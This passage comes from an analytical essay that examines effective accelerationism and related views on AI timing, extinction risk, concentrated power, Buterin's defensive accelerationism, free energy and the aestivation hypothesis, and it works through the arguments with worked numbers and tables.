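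In Jones's models, AI adds to the risk of extinction, and people accept that risk in exchange for the benefits. Someone who cared only about human survival would not use AI.

### Bostrom on when to launch

In "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom told utilitarians to put safety far ahead of speed. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he considers only people now alive and reaches a conclusion much closer to the accelerationists' view. He compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

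The average person has about 40 years left to live. If superintelligence cured ageing, so that people died only as often as healthy 20-year-olds do now, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then raise average life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below about 97% (1 − 40/1,400). If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the threshold would fall to 33%.

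Bostrom then allows for waiting while safety research goes on. The best delay, in years, is

t = (1/r) × ln[ p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

where p is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which research shrinks it, m₀ is today's death rate (1 in 40 a year) and m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch (1 in 1,400). If the result is negative, people should launch at once. The table applies the formula to nine cases.

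| Risk if launched today | Research cuts it by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

The delays are longest when research makes moderate progress. If it makes almost none, waiting achieves little while people go on dying, so under the formula the best choice is to launch immediately, even with a 50% chance of killing everyone.

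In other versions, Bostrom adds a preference for the near future, which usually lengthens the delay, and a better quality of life after the launch, which shortens it. He also expects safety research to speed up once the finished system exists and researchers can test it. He therefore suggests moving quickly until then and pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This programme is much more cautious than Verdon's. Bostrom also notes that a pause could backfire if it comes too early, pushes the work towards less careful developers, or lets faster chips pile up so that progress jumps when the pause ends.

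Bostrom's conclusion depends almost entirely on his choice to count only existing people. A 97% chance of extinction would appal anyone who cares about later generations. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a forum, he explained that he had also planned to study the timing that minimizes existential risk, but had left it for later work that "might never get done". In a reply to readers of the LessWrong version, he wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom still calls the paper an argument for accelerationism and finds that position "abhorrent".

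Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) compares the one-off risk of launching an advanced AI with the other dangers that build up while the world waits. If a successful launch would end those dangers, someone who cares only about survival should wait as long as another year lowers the risk of the launch by more than the other dangers add that year.

Suppose that launching today carries a 10% risk and that research cuts it by 10% a year. Bostrom's formula then recommends no delay. The rule for survival recommends the following:

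| Other dangers, per year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 (natural dangers only) | 87 years | 0.001% |
| 0.1% | 22 years | 0.9% |
| 1% | 16 months | 8.7% |

Survival alone can justify developing AI quickly only if the world is already very dangerous for other reasons, or if waiting does little to make AI safer. An accelerationist can reasonably argue for either. Safety research might stall without more powerful systems to study, and a pause in one country might only give another the lead. But these are claims about how AI development works, and the asteroid example has no bearing on them.

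### Safety through energy and space settlement

Some advocates of settling space argue that growth eventually makes civilization almost impossible to destroy. They think the turning point comes when a civilization uses about 0.03% of the Sun's power, or 1.7 on the Kardashev scale. Such a civilization could send probes carrying life to every cluster of galaxies within reach, perhaps ten million of them, at 99.99999% of the speed of light. The expansion of the universe would eventually carry the clusters too far apart for anything to travel between them, after which no single disaster could destroy them all, even one spreading at the speed of light.

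The energy requirement is feasible in theory. A one-tonne probe at that speed has about 2 × 10²³ joules of kinetic energy, so ten million of them would need as much energy as the Sun gives off in an hour and a half. But most of the probes would also have to slow down when they arrived, and nobody knows how to build a machine that could survive the trip and then start a living society.

Settlements in different galaxies would become safe from each other only long after their launch. Ord estimates that about one part in five billion of the galaxies within our reach is lost each year. At that rate, a disaster that left here at the speed of light a billion years from now could still reach about four-fifths of the galaxies now within our reach. A delay of a century or two is negligible compared with the wait for the settlements to be safe from each other.

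Distance would protect people from slower disasters much sooner. A self-sustaining town on Mars would survive an asteroid that hit the Earth, and settlements around other stars would probably survive a nuclear war here. If ten settlements each had an independent 10% chance of dying out, the chance of losing all of them would be one in ten billion. But if there were also a 1% chance of something that killed them all, such as a hostile AI that travelled with the settlers or followed them, the total risk would be about 1%, and adding more settlements would not lower it. A civilization that used 0.03% of the Sun's power but stayed in one place would gain none of the protection that distance gives.

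Reaching that level of energy use would take about 1,100 years at 2% growth and twice as long at 1%. The extra 1,100 years would add only about one in 800 to the risk of natural extinction. But if the risk from human-made dangers stayed at 0.1% a year, the chance of a catastrophe in that time would be two in three. The strongest argument for getting there sooner is therefore again Trammell and Aschenbrenner's. It has the same weakness here, because AI is likely to become powerful enough to threaten us many centuries before the probes could leave, and the settlements can't protect us if we die before building them.

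The energy would also be dangerous, because each of those one-tonne probes would carry about as much energy as the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. A civilization that could launch ten million of them could easily deflect an asteroid, but it would have to make sure that nobody aimed a probe at its own planet.

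## Concentrated power as the accelerationists' other catastrophe

Making sure that nobody aims a probe at the Earth seems to require a strong central authority, which Verdon fears more than AI. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2023, he called the concentration of AI in the hands of a very few people "one of the biggest existential risks". He worried most about what he called "the darkest timeline", in which the government and the companies that control the flow of information might form an alliance, keep AI for themselves and even convince the public that it had never existed.

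He described it in more detail on Manifold in 2026, imagining the stagnant Earth that an asteroid destroys. Its world government would absorb the leading laboratories and tell the public that ordinary people can't be trusted with AI. Its single AI would understand how people think well enough to "engineer consent for anything", so elections might continue but would no longer matter.

The fear of concentrated power is conventional. In 2002 Bostrom described a world government that nobody could overthrow, and Ord's "world in chains" is much the same. Verdon disagrees with them about the most likely cause, which he thinks is attempts to make AI safe.

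Hsu argued that controls on powerful AI would have to cover the whole planet, because if every country except Singapore stopped building it, Singapore would win. Whoever ran the controls could then control everybody else. Verdon added that such a position attracts people who want power, so its creator's good intentions don't help for long. He thinks Amodei is a good person, but anyone who took over Amodei's company would get its AI too. He said something like this had just happened, when the American government used Anthropic's model for warfare against the company's wishes and other customers lost access to it.

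The step from Singapore to world government is too quick. Training a leading AI system takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, and one company in Taiwan makes most of them, so a few governments could enforce a limit for some years without mass surveillance. International inspectors check nuclear sites in most countries without a world government, though North Korea expelled them and built a bomb. Verdon's argument is stronger against a permanent ban, because more people would need watching as chips and training methods improve.

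### A tyranny that grows

If a world government stopped growth, that would already be a catastrophe by the founders' measure. Concentrated power is a separate catastrophe only if it would be bad even while growth continued.

Suppose one ruler with one AI builds reactors and solar power stations as fast as physics allows, and everyone is afraid of the police. This world does better by the energy measure than a free one that grows more slowly. It might well grow faster than a free world because a single ruler could mostly do without armed forces, which now take about 2.5% of the world's income. Rival companies also often pay for the same research twice, which a single ruler could avoid.

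China is an awkward case for the view that freedom and growth go together. Its energy use has roughly quadrupled since 2000 under one-party rule, while America's has barely changed. Verdon could fairly answer that Chinese companies compete fiercely with each other, but that would mean growth needs competition between companies, which a dictator could allow while forbidding other freedoms.

Verdon plainly would not accept that bargain. He told Hsu that he "would rather die than let that outcome happen", and that it's no way to live. Somebody who cared only about growth would have no reason to say this about a tyranny that grew. He seems to value freedom for its own sake, although it isn't among the four goals of 2022. To object by the founders' measure to a singleton, a single decision-maker with effective control of the world, he has to show that it would adapt more slowly or collapse.

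### What Fisher's theorem says about variety

On Manifold, Verdon said that "the speed at which we traverse any fitness landscape is bounded by the variance", and credited the idea to theorems by Ronald Fisher. A fitness landscape is an imaginary terrain where each point is a possible design and its height represents how well that design does.

Fisher published his theorem in 1930. Natural selection, he showed, raises the average fitness of a population at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. For organisms that copy themselves exactly, the theorem reduces to

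d(r̄)/dt = Var(r)

Here r is the growth rate of each strain and r̄ is the average growth rate of the population.

If half the bacteria in a dish belong to a strain that grows by 3% an hour and half to a strain that grows by 1%, the average growth rate is 2%. Each strain differs from the average by one percentage point, so the variance is 0.01², or 0.0001, and the average rises by 0.01 percentage points an hour. If the strains grew at 4% and 0%, the average would still be 2%, but it would rise four times as fast. If both grew at 2%, it wouldn't rise. So when selection is the only source of change, Verdon is right that a population without variety can't adapt.

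But selection also uses up the variety it depends on. In the original dish, the faster strain makes up 88% of the cells after 100 hours and 99% after 230. By then the variance has fallen to a twenty-fifth of its original value and adaptation has nearly stopped, and only new mutations can restart it.

Fisher was also describing only one of the forces that act on a population. In species that reproduce sexually, his theorem counts only the variation that parents reliably pass on, and only the change that selection causes directly. The environment may also get worse. If the bacteria run out of sugar, selection can keep favouring the better strain while the whole population dies.

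Verdon needs more than the example of bacteria to make his case about markets and AI. Engineers can reject a bad design before anyone builds it, so they depend less on variety than bacteria do. An organization can also create variety on purpose. Verdon told Fridman that companies sometimes have two units work on similar technology and drop the one that does worse. A world government could do the same with fifty laboratories. The Manhattan Project, which the American government ran in secret, pursued several ways of making bomb fuel at once because nobody knew which would work.

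Hsu raised a better objection, that people who fear AI would accept as much variety as they could get, provided the chance of disaster for humans stayed as low as possible. Verdon replied that this is impossible because breakthroughs come from the same rare, extreme events that a cautious society would suppress. He compared accelerationists to investors, whose wealth compounds while other people keep their money safely out of the market.

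Investors do make that trade, though. If a bet triples your stake nine times out of ten and otherwise loses it, someone who stakes everything they own 20 times in a row has a 12% chance of having anything left. Someone who stakes half of their wealth each time can never lose it all, and would be about 65,000 times as rich after 18 wins and two losses. The second gambler also takes every bet, but limits how much each one can lose. Whether anyone can limit the damage from AI in this way is a fair question, but Fisher's theorem has no bearing on it.

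### What a central mind can know, and how it fails

Verdon's other argument concerns information. He asked Fridman to imagine a company whose 10,000 employees all report to the chief executive. If each got ten minutes, one round of meetings would take 42 working weeks. Real companies have layers of managers, so someone with five reports can check on each of them every week, while people higher up look at more of the company less often. Verdon thinks nature and business have both converged on this arrangement, and he doubts that even an AI could run 10,000 people directly. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no planner can gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people.

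This is a good reason not to let one giant model decide everything, but a weaker reason to think that a singleton would fail, because an AI can copy itself. Thousands of copies could each manage a factory using local information while all pursuing the same goal, which would leave the world under unified control.

Verdon's point about failure survives this objection better. If one node controls a system, a single fault there brings everything down, and anyone who captures the node captures the whole. He borrowed the idea from quantum computing, where the best error-correction methods are hierarchical and local. Adding copies doesn't solve this problem, because they share the same flaws. In the mid-20th century, a fungus destroyed most of the world's commercial plantations of the Gros Michel banana, whose plants were all clones. Buterin (2026) has a similar worry about AI in *AI With Us, Not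 Without Us*, which describes a future of vast data centres that are all copies of one another.

But competition doesn't guarantee variety. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many rival banks had bought the same kinds of mortgage debt, and they got into trouble together. AI companies also compete hard while training similar models on similar text with similar chips.

By 2026 Verdon had softened his position, saying on Manifold that he used to want no centralization at all but now thinks a balance is important. He argued that since only a few bits of information can reach the top, only a few bits of control should come back down. His example was the Federal Reserve, which sets a single interest rate and leaves the rest to companies. He could imagine some regulation of AI, though he'd prefer none until people understand the technology better.

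His rule doesn't obviously favour his side in the debate over a pause. A cap on the computing power anyone may use to train a model is also a single number, and companies could do as they liked below it. It is much cruder than the detailed rulebooks he objects to, and by his own reasoning that counts in its favour. He can still say that governments would cheat or abuse it. He told his interviewers that America and China would continue in secret even if they agreed to stop.

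### One better replicator

In July 2026 an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" objected that one better replicator could take nearly all the energy. It's hard to see what would be wrong with that by the founders' measure.

Fisher's theorem gives roon's objection some support, since the better strain in the dish ended up with almost everything. This has also happened on a larger scale. Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated in 2018 that humans and their livestock make up about 96% of the mass of all mammals. Humans became much better at capturing energy and took most of what was available, even though wild mammals were no worse at finding food than before.

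Verdon's own forecast that everything will converge on whatever grows most points the same way, since convergence is the opposite of variety.

The usual defence of variety among AI systems comes from ecology. In the 1930s the Soviet biologist Georgy Gause grew pairs of single-celled species together. When both ate the same food in the same place, one died out, but when one fed near the surface and the other at the bottom, both survived. AI systems could likewise specialize, and some already do. But they all need electricity and chips, so a system that was better at getting those might displace even the specialists.

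How quickly this happens depends on how growth works. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that also makes podcasts, Vitalik Buterin pointed out that if every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, the ratios between them never change. If growth speeds up as AI improves, a small lead widens. Suppose each developer's growth rate is proportional to its current size, and one starts 10% ahead:

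| | Leader | Follower | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 times |
| When the leader has grown tenfold | 11 | 5.5 | 2 times |
| When the leader has grown a hundredfold | 110 | 10 | 11 times |

Buterin thinks a sudden leap would be even worse, because whoever first found a way to multiply computing power by 100 could use that power to find all the other improvements before anyone else.

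Verdon's evidence against this is that rivals have always appeared. In 2023 he listed OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Mistral, and the leading American companies were still within a few months of each other in 2026. This supports his claim for the past few years, but it is less reassuring if growth speeds up, because a three-month lead would then matter far more than it does now.

He also proposes ways to keep rivals roughly equal in power. On Manifold he recommended open-source AI, which anyone can download and run, and said that everyone should eventually own a personal AI on their own computer. He wants the US Constitution to protect the output of AI systems, as it protects free speech, and ownership of the hardware to run them, as it protects the right to bear arms. These are sensible safeguards against a monopoly, but if the best replicator tends to take everything, people have to hold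 the winner back deliberately, which is the kind of interference with the process that the founders usually oppose.

### Buterin's defensive accelerationism

Buterin offers the best-developed version of accelerationism that accepts this. *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) appeared a month after Andreessen's manifesto and shared much of its enthusiasm. Buterin rejected the idea that the best we can do is keep the world as it is with a little less greed, but he thought that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed, and that companies seeking profit won't find the right direction automatically.

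He illustrated this with three pictures of a traveller on a road. In the accelerationist's picture, a bear is chasing the traveller and a bright castle lies ahead, so he only has to run. In the pessimist's picture, the bright castle is behind him and a dark one lies ahead. In Buterin's, the bear is still there, but the road forks towards both castles, so the traveller has to keep moving and choose a road.

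Vitalik Buterin wants to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves without making anyone their ruler, an approach he calls d/acc. These include vaccines and clean indoor air against disease, secure software against hackers, and tools that help people judge what's true without relying on a central authority. He thinks freedom does best where defending is easier than attacking, and cites Switzerland, whose mountains have helped it stay independent.

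Buterin's proposal to build defences first fills a gap in Verdon's programme, because giving everyone equal power doesn't make them safe from each other. Verdon told his interviewers that the cure for a harmful use of AI is a better AI on the other side. That works only when defence is about as easy as attack. If everyone had an AI that could design a deadly virus, and one person in a million wanted to use it, there would be about 8,000 attackers. The defenders might need months to make a vaccine, as they did for COVID-19 even with new technology.

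Buterin also takes extinction more seriously than Verdon does. He put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI at around 10% in 2023 and at 8% or 9% a year later. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, called this a "maximally inconvenient probability". Wiblin argued that the benefits of speed would clearly outweigh the risk if it were one in 10,000, and that racing ahead would be crazy if it were one in two, but that between 1% and 10% it's hard to say. Buterin agreed.

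He gives equal weight to Verdon's fear. He said that if people respond to the danger by putting all power into one organization, they create "the most powerful Big Brother from which there is no escape". Wiblin thought the essay might be the only thing that both Andreessen and a popular account warning about AI extinction had shared approvingly.

By January 2025, Buterin thought that superintelligence might be only five years away and defensive technology might not arrive in time. Bitcoinist, a cryptocurrency news site, quotes him as writing that to avoid destruction or an "irreversible trap", "we also have to slow down the bad", with regulations that may upset powerful people. He suggested starting with legal liability for those who make, deploy and use AI. If that proved too weak, he proposed a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical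 moment.

Under this scheme, the large chips used for AI would need new signatures every week from several international bodies. The signatures would unlock every chip or none, so the bodies couldn't switch off their enemies' machines and keep their friends' running. That answers much of Hsu's argument, because the power to stop everybody, including yourself, is much less useful to a tyrant than the power to choose who stops. It also fits Verdon's rule that only a few bits of control should come from the top. The scheme would still fail if a country built chips without the lock, and a body that could threaten to shut down the world's AI would have some bargaining power, even if carrying out the threat hurt its own members.

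### The debate between Verdon and Buterin

Verdon and Buterin debated for more than an hour and a half in a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), a podcast from the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen's firm. It came out on 25 March, and the firm rebroadcast it on 9 April as a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). The two men spent much of the first half hour on thermodynamics and entropy before reaching their central disagreement, which the producers summarized as whether people can steer acceleration or whether it is beyond their control.

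Verdon calls progress inevitable, but he said on Manifold that the world is far more steerable than people think, and that he wants to steer American policy, public opinion and the direction of technology. He accepts steering at least when people do it by starting companies and changing minds, so his disagreement with Buterin is better described as one about who may steer and whether they may ever slow technology down.

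They both distrust any plan that depends on good people staying in charge, and both favour open-source AI. They differ more on which futures count as disasters. The table draws on their statements between 2022 and 2026, and some entries are inferences.

| Outcome | Verdon | Buterin |
|---|---|---|
| One government or company controls AI for good | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| AI kills everyone | Very unlikely; he gives no probability, and the energy measure would not count it as a loss if AI kept growing | Catastrophe, with a chance of roughly one in ten |
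| Technology stops advancing | Catastrophe | Disaster, because the old dangers catch up with us |
| Governments cut computing power for a year or two | A step towards world government | An acceptable last resort |
| Machines gradually leave unaugmented people behind | Expected, and he is at peace with it | A danger that people should work to avoid |

The second row matters most for the definition of existential risk. Buterin can rank tyranny and extinction on the same scale because both destroy what he cares about, people who run their own lives. Verdon has to appeal to freedom to explain why tyranny is so bad, and to some other value to explain why extinction would be.

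Buterin has since applied his view to the AI companies themselves. In December 2026, EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* reported on an essay in which he answers Scott Alexander and rejects "Plan C", under which a supposedly safe company would try to gain a decisive lead. Verdon had accused Anthropic of something similar that summer, so the two agree on this point. But Buterin's proposed safeguards include open access to models, cryptographic checks and international oversight, and Verdon would probably see the last as the beginning of the world government he fears.

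## How the measure had changed by 2026

Verdon and Buterin disagreed partly about what makes a future bad, and a few months after their debate Verdon gave a new answer. In the July 2026 interview on Manifold, he said he was trying to maximize "the coherence time of civilization", or how long it holds together. Capturing free energy had become the way to measure progress towards that goal. In an earlier recording, AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos*, he had measured progress by "the scope and scale of civilization".

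### What it means to persist

The phrase probably comes from quantum computing, Verdon's old field. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, and a qubit's coherence time is how long it keeps its state before outside disturbances scramble it, often less than a thousandth of a second in superconducting chips. A qubit keeps its state longest when nothing touches it, but then it computes nothing, so engineers care about how many operations it can finish before it fails, not coherence time alone. The phrase doesn't make clear whether Verdon wants civilization to last longer or to do more in the time it has.

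The plateau on which ten billion people live happily on 20 trillion watts was a catastrophe by the 2022 measure, but under the new goal it would be a triumph if it lasted a billion years. The new goal therefore allows more stagnation than Bostrom's definition of existential risk does.

Verdon still expects such a society to fail. He told Hsu that a stiff system cracks when the world around it changes, and that people who hide in a corner may be safe for a while but die eventually. On this view, stagnation is bad because it shortens a civilization's life. This is an empirical claim, and Japan's slow decades and the long history of poor but durable societies count against it, at least over centuries.

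Persistence also depends on what has to stay the same. The Roman Empire ended in 476 if only the western half counts and in 1453 if Constantinople does. *Pattern, Persist!* (2026) offers a general definition of what persists, "a pattern whose compressed identity survives the filter of time". A pattern's compressed identity is roughly the shortest description that still identifies it. But somebody has to decide what goes into the description. Our civilization ends when machines replace us if its description includes human beings, but it continues if the description includes only intelligent matter that captures energy.

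### Pleasure and pain as signals

Verdon proposes persistence as an alternative to hedonic utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize pleasure and minimize suffering. He associates that view with effective altruism, though he admitted he didn't know whether all effective altruists hold it, and many don't. He thinks hedonic utilitarianism leads to slot machines, TikTok and "wireheading", the direct stimulation of the brain's pleasure circuits. In experiments in the 1950s and 1960s, rats pressed a lever thousands of times to send current into their own brains, and some chose the current over food until they starved.

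Verdon calls pleasure and pain a "biased and noisy estimator" of how likely we are to persist. Pain is a sign that we might die, and the pain of a break-up follows a fall in our chances of passing on our genes. But the estimate is often wrong. Sugar tastes good even when we have plenty, because our ancestors rarely had enough to eat, and many cancers don't hurt until it is too late. He would rather aim at persistence itself and measure it with physics.

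He is right that few people want only to maximize pleasant feelings. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give anyone a lifetime of wonderful experiences, none of them real, and he expected most of us to refuse to plug in. But people who refuse usually want real friends or want to do something with their lives. Their refusal doesn't suggest that they want to persist as long as possible.

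Pain also matters when it is no longer a useful signal. A man in the last days of an incurable illness can do nothing to survive, and morphine may not prolong his life. If pain matters only as an estimate of persistence, his doctor has no reason to give him morphine, yet nearly everyone thinks she has a very strong one. Evolution may well explain why we feel pain without explaining why pain is bad.

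A reader who commented on Hsu's post of the interview thought that the essence of consciousness is the ability to feel pleasure and pain, and to seek one and avoid the other. If that's right, it is another reason Verdon can't value conscious machines while dismissing suffering.

Persistence can go wrong in the same way as pleasure. Cyanobacteria have lasted for more than two billion years without thinking. A dictatorship might last for a million years, and Verdon said he would rather die than live under one, so he doesn't put persistence first. In *Permanence*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković discusses an idea from a 2002 novel by Karl Schroeder, that intelligence may be a temporary adaptation that species lose once they fit their surroundings well enough to do without it. If so, maximizing persistence might eventually mean giving up intelligence.

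The energy measure doesn't exclude wireheading either. Machines could build solar collectors around the Sun and use the power to keep trillions of people drugged and wearing headsets. That civilization would rank far above ours on the Kardashev scale, and it could last as long as the Sun if the machines maintained it. It would therefore count as a success by both of Verdon's measures.

### Two quantities called free energy

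Verdon hopes to strengthen his theory with the work of Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London. organism.earth's *Guillaume Verdon* quotes Verdon as saying in 2024 that predictive power lets us store energy in our environment. In 2026 he added that systems get smarter so that the world surprises them less, and that this goes together with capturing more free energy. He said he had teamed up with people from Friston's lab and that papers were on the way. None seem to have come out by early December 2026.

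Friston's variational free energy is a different quantity from the one physicists use.

| | Thermodynamic free energy | Variational free energy |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | How much work a system can do | How badly a model of the world fits what its owner senses |
| Unit | Joules | None; it is a pure number |
| What should happen to it | Verdon wants civilization to capture more | Friston's organisms keep it low |

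Variational free energy has two parts:

F = −ln p(o) + D

Here p(o) is the probability of the observation o under the model, so the first part is large when the observation is surprising. D measures how far a person's beliefs are from those the evidence supports.

Suppose you hear a crash in the kitchen at night. You had thought there was a 1% chance of a burglar in there and a 99% chance of only the cat. A burglar would make such a noise half the time and the cat 5% of the time, so the crash had a probability of about 5.5%. The first part of F, the surprise, is the negative natural log of that probability, about 2.9. Given the crash, the chance of a burglar is about 9%. If you panic and put it at 50%, F is about 3.5, and it falls to 2.9 if you lower your estimate to 9%. You can also act to make future nights less surprising, for example by shutting the cat out. Friston calls this combination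 of perceiving and acting "active inference".

This calculation does not measure anything in joules. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) explains that the formula has the same form as thermodynamic free energy, and that researchers are still exploring physical interpretations of it. Verdon told Hsu that "free energy is energy minus entropy", which leaves out temperature. Physicists often omit temperature by choosing convenient units, but without it the same words describe both thermodynamic free energy and the quantity calculated here, so the two are easy to confuse.

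To link the two, his papers would have to show that a system whose predictions improve also captures more joules, and that the extra joules make it last longer. The first step is plausible for animals, since an animal that learns where berries grow eats better, but it isn't a law that covers everything that predicts. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) proves that uncertainty in today's language models isn't coupled to the energy they use, whereas a wrong prediction in a brain can change its activity and its demand for energy. The paper suggests building hardware in which errors use energy until the machine corrects them.

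Others have tried to establish parts of the link between thermodynamics and growth. *BEDS* (2026) derives the energy needed to maintain information against dissipation. Like England's limit on copying, this is a minimum, and it gives no reason to use more energy than that. *On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025) comes closer to Verdon. It treats minimizing free energy as equivalent to maximizing entropy under local energetic constraints, and suggests that one principle may describe both intelligence and the evolution of the universe. But the result depends on the constraints, as it did for Lotka, and nobody has worked out what they are for a civilization.

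Friston's theory is also about staying within bounds. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) lists the theory's assumptions, including that a system keeps to a restricted range of states whose probabilities don't change over time. A human body fits this description well, since it dies if its temperature strays more than a few degrees from 37 °C, but a civilization that doubles its energy use every 35 years does not. Verdon could answer that a civilization keeps some things steady, such as its food supply, by letting others grow. He would then have to explain which things must stay steady and why the rest have to grow forever.

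Critics of Friston have long asked why organisms, if they want to avoid surprise, don't sit in a dark room where nothing happens. Friston and his colleagues answered that animals expect to eat and move about, so a dark room would soon surprise them. By the same reasoning, a civilization that expected to live on 20 trillion watts would avoid surprise by staying at that level. Whether it should grow depends on what it expects and wants, which Friston's theory takes as given.

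The theory also describes whatever survives. According to *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026), we can model anything that keeps its structure over time "as if" it minimized variational free energy. The researcher Maxwell Ramstead, quoted in *The Physics of Survival*, compares the principle to a second law of thermodynamics for open systems and says that anything that exists follows it. If so, the Amish follow it as well as Silicon Valley does for as long as each lasts, and the principle gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

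### Spending energy or making it last

Persistence and growth conflict most plainly when a civilization lives off a fixed store of energy. If the store is E and the civilization uses power P, it lasts for E/P, so doubling its power use halves the time it lasts.

The deuterium in the oceans, a heavy form of hydrogen that could fuel fusion reactors, holds roughly 10³¹ joules. The table starts from today's energy use of 20 trillion watts and ignores waste heat, which would make the Earth uninhabitable long before growing energy use exhausted the deuterium.

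| Energy use | How long the deuterium lasts |
|---|---|
| Stays at today's level | 16 billion years |
| Doubles once, then stays level | 8 billion years |
| Grows by 1% a year | 1,900 years |
| Grows by 2% a year | 990 years |

At 2% growth, finding a second set of oceans would add only 35 years.

Sunlight is different because the Sun shines whether or not anyone collects its light. Building solar collectors sooner doesn't make the Sun burn out sooner, so this kind of growth doesn't shorten the time a civilization can last. Growth can also make a civilization safer, as Verdon says, if the energy goes into things like asteroid defences. Some growth probably helps a civilization last, but at some point more growth starts to use up what the civilization will need later.

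Better technology can ease the conflict. For Verdon, the ultimate good is the wattage of civilization multiplied by the intelligence it gets from each watt. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) makes a similar calculation, multiplying a civilization's power by the share it devotes to thinking and by the efficiency of its computers. If Verdon's company delivered its hoped-for 10,000-fold gain in efficiency, a fixed store of energy could support the same amount of thinking for 10,000 times as long. Yet that gain wouldn't raise civilization's place on the Kardashev scale, which measures only power and so leaves out one of the two factors in Verdon's ultimate good. A 10,000-fold increase in power would raise it by 0.4.

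### Sleeping until the universe cools

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, take the conflict much further. They argue that a civilization that wants to do as much computation as possible with its energy should expand quickly, then stop and wait for more than a trillion years. They call this aestivation, after the way animals sleep through a hot summer, and propose it as a reason why we see no aliens.

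The argument rests on a limit that the physicist Rolf Landauer found in 1961. Erasing one bit of information at temperature T costs at least

kT ln 2

joules. A clever enough computer can avoid most erasures by running its steps reversibly, but it still has to erase bits to correct errors. The coldest place to dump the heat will eventually be the faint radiation that fills space, which is now at 2.7 kelvin. As the universe expands, this falls towards a floor of about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, which it reaches in about 1.4 trillion years. Each joule would then pay for 10³⁰ times as many erasures as it does today. By their figures, the mass of the Earth, turned into energy at that point, would support more computation than the whole observable universe would now.

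Even after the wait, a civilization that uses its energy faster computes less in total, because it gives off more heat and runs warmer, so erasing each bit takes more energy. Sandberg and colleagues find that total computation is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the power, so using energy 10,000 times as fast cuts the total to a tenth. The table compares two civilizations that each spread across a cluster of galaxies and use up the same amount of matter.

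| | Faster | Slower |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 5.7 × 10²¹ watts, like a dim star | 10¹⁰ watts, like a large power station |
| Time until the energy runs out | 10³³ years | 5.7 × 10⁴⁴ years |
| Bits it can erase | 2.5 × 10⁹⁰ | 2.1 × 10⁹³ |
| Place on the Kardashev scale | 1.58 | 0.40 |

(The paper prints 10⁸⁰ erasures for the faster one, but its own formula gives about 10⁹⁰. The slower one may be impossible, because protons might decay long before it finished.)

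The slower civilization does more than 800 times as much computation as present-day humanity, yet ranks below it. On Manifold, Hsu illustrated e/acc's idea of goodness with aliens who visit our solar system and admire us for capturing half of the Sun's energy, and Verdon agreed that this was a fair picture. The same aliens could fail to notice the slower civilization.

Sleeping would require political conditions that Verdon would hate. The civilization must act as a singleton and leave machines on guard to stop latecomers or impatient members of its own society from using the energy early. A ban on acceleration would have to hold for over a trillion years. Sandberg and colleagues also think the potential gain from waiting strengthens Bostrom's case for putting safety first, since an early extinction would forfeit so much more.

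Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, found a mistake in the hypothesis's physics. Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, had helped to found the theory of reversible computing. A computer doesn't have to release its entropy into space. Suppose a civilization has a hot rock and a cold rock. An engine running between them can power the erasing of bits and push the entropy into the cold rock until the two are equally warm. The number of bits it can erase depends on how far the rocks are from equilibrium, not on the temperature of space, so the civilization gains nothing by waiting for space to cool.

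Waiting pays only after the civilization controls all the matter it can reach and has worn out every such difference within it. It can then run an engine between its uniformly warm matter, at temperature T_R, and the colder sky, at T, and erase a number of bits proportional to

T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T)

If a civilization acts when the sky is half as warm as its matter, this comes to 0.31. If it waits until the sky is 100 times colder than its matter, this comes to 94, about 300 times as many. Until then, the cooling sky is an extra reason to gather matter early, even matter with no usable energy of its own, because a civilization can use it to trap cold radiation.

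The reply gives an accelerationist who cares about the very long run a reason to hurry into space, but no reason to use energy quickly once it is under control. Bennett and colleagues note that running a computer faster creates more waste, roughly in proportion to its speed, though errors that build up over time also make it wasteful to run too slowly. The Kardashev scale ranks a civilization by the power it uses, so using energy faster raises its rank. Sandberg and colleagues treat resources as means to whatever a civilization values, and on that view an untouched store is an asset.

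They also argue that there is no need to rush to capture starlight. A typical star radiates away only about 0.07% of its mass over its lifetime, so a civilization that could turn matter into energy more completely would lose very little by letting the stars shine for now.

### The Kardashev scale in SpaceX's filings

While Verdon was moving towards persistence as a measure, Musk was using the Kardashev scale to pitch SpaceX to investors. SpaceX absorbed his AI company xAI in February 2026 and sold shares to the public in June. Verdon said on Manifold that Musk's pitch was "straight up e/acc gospel".

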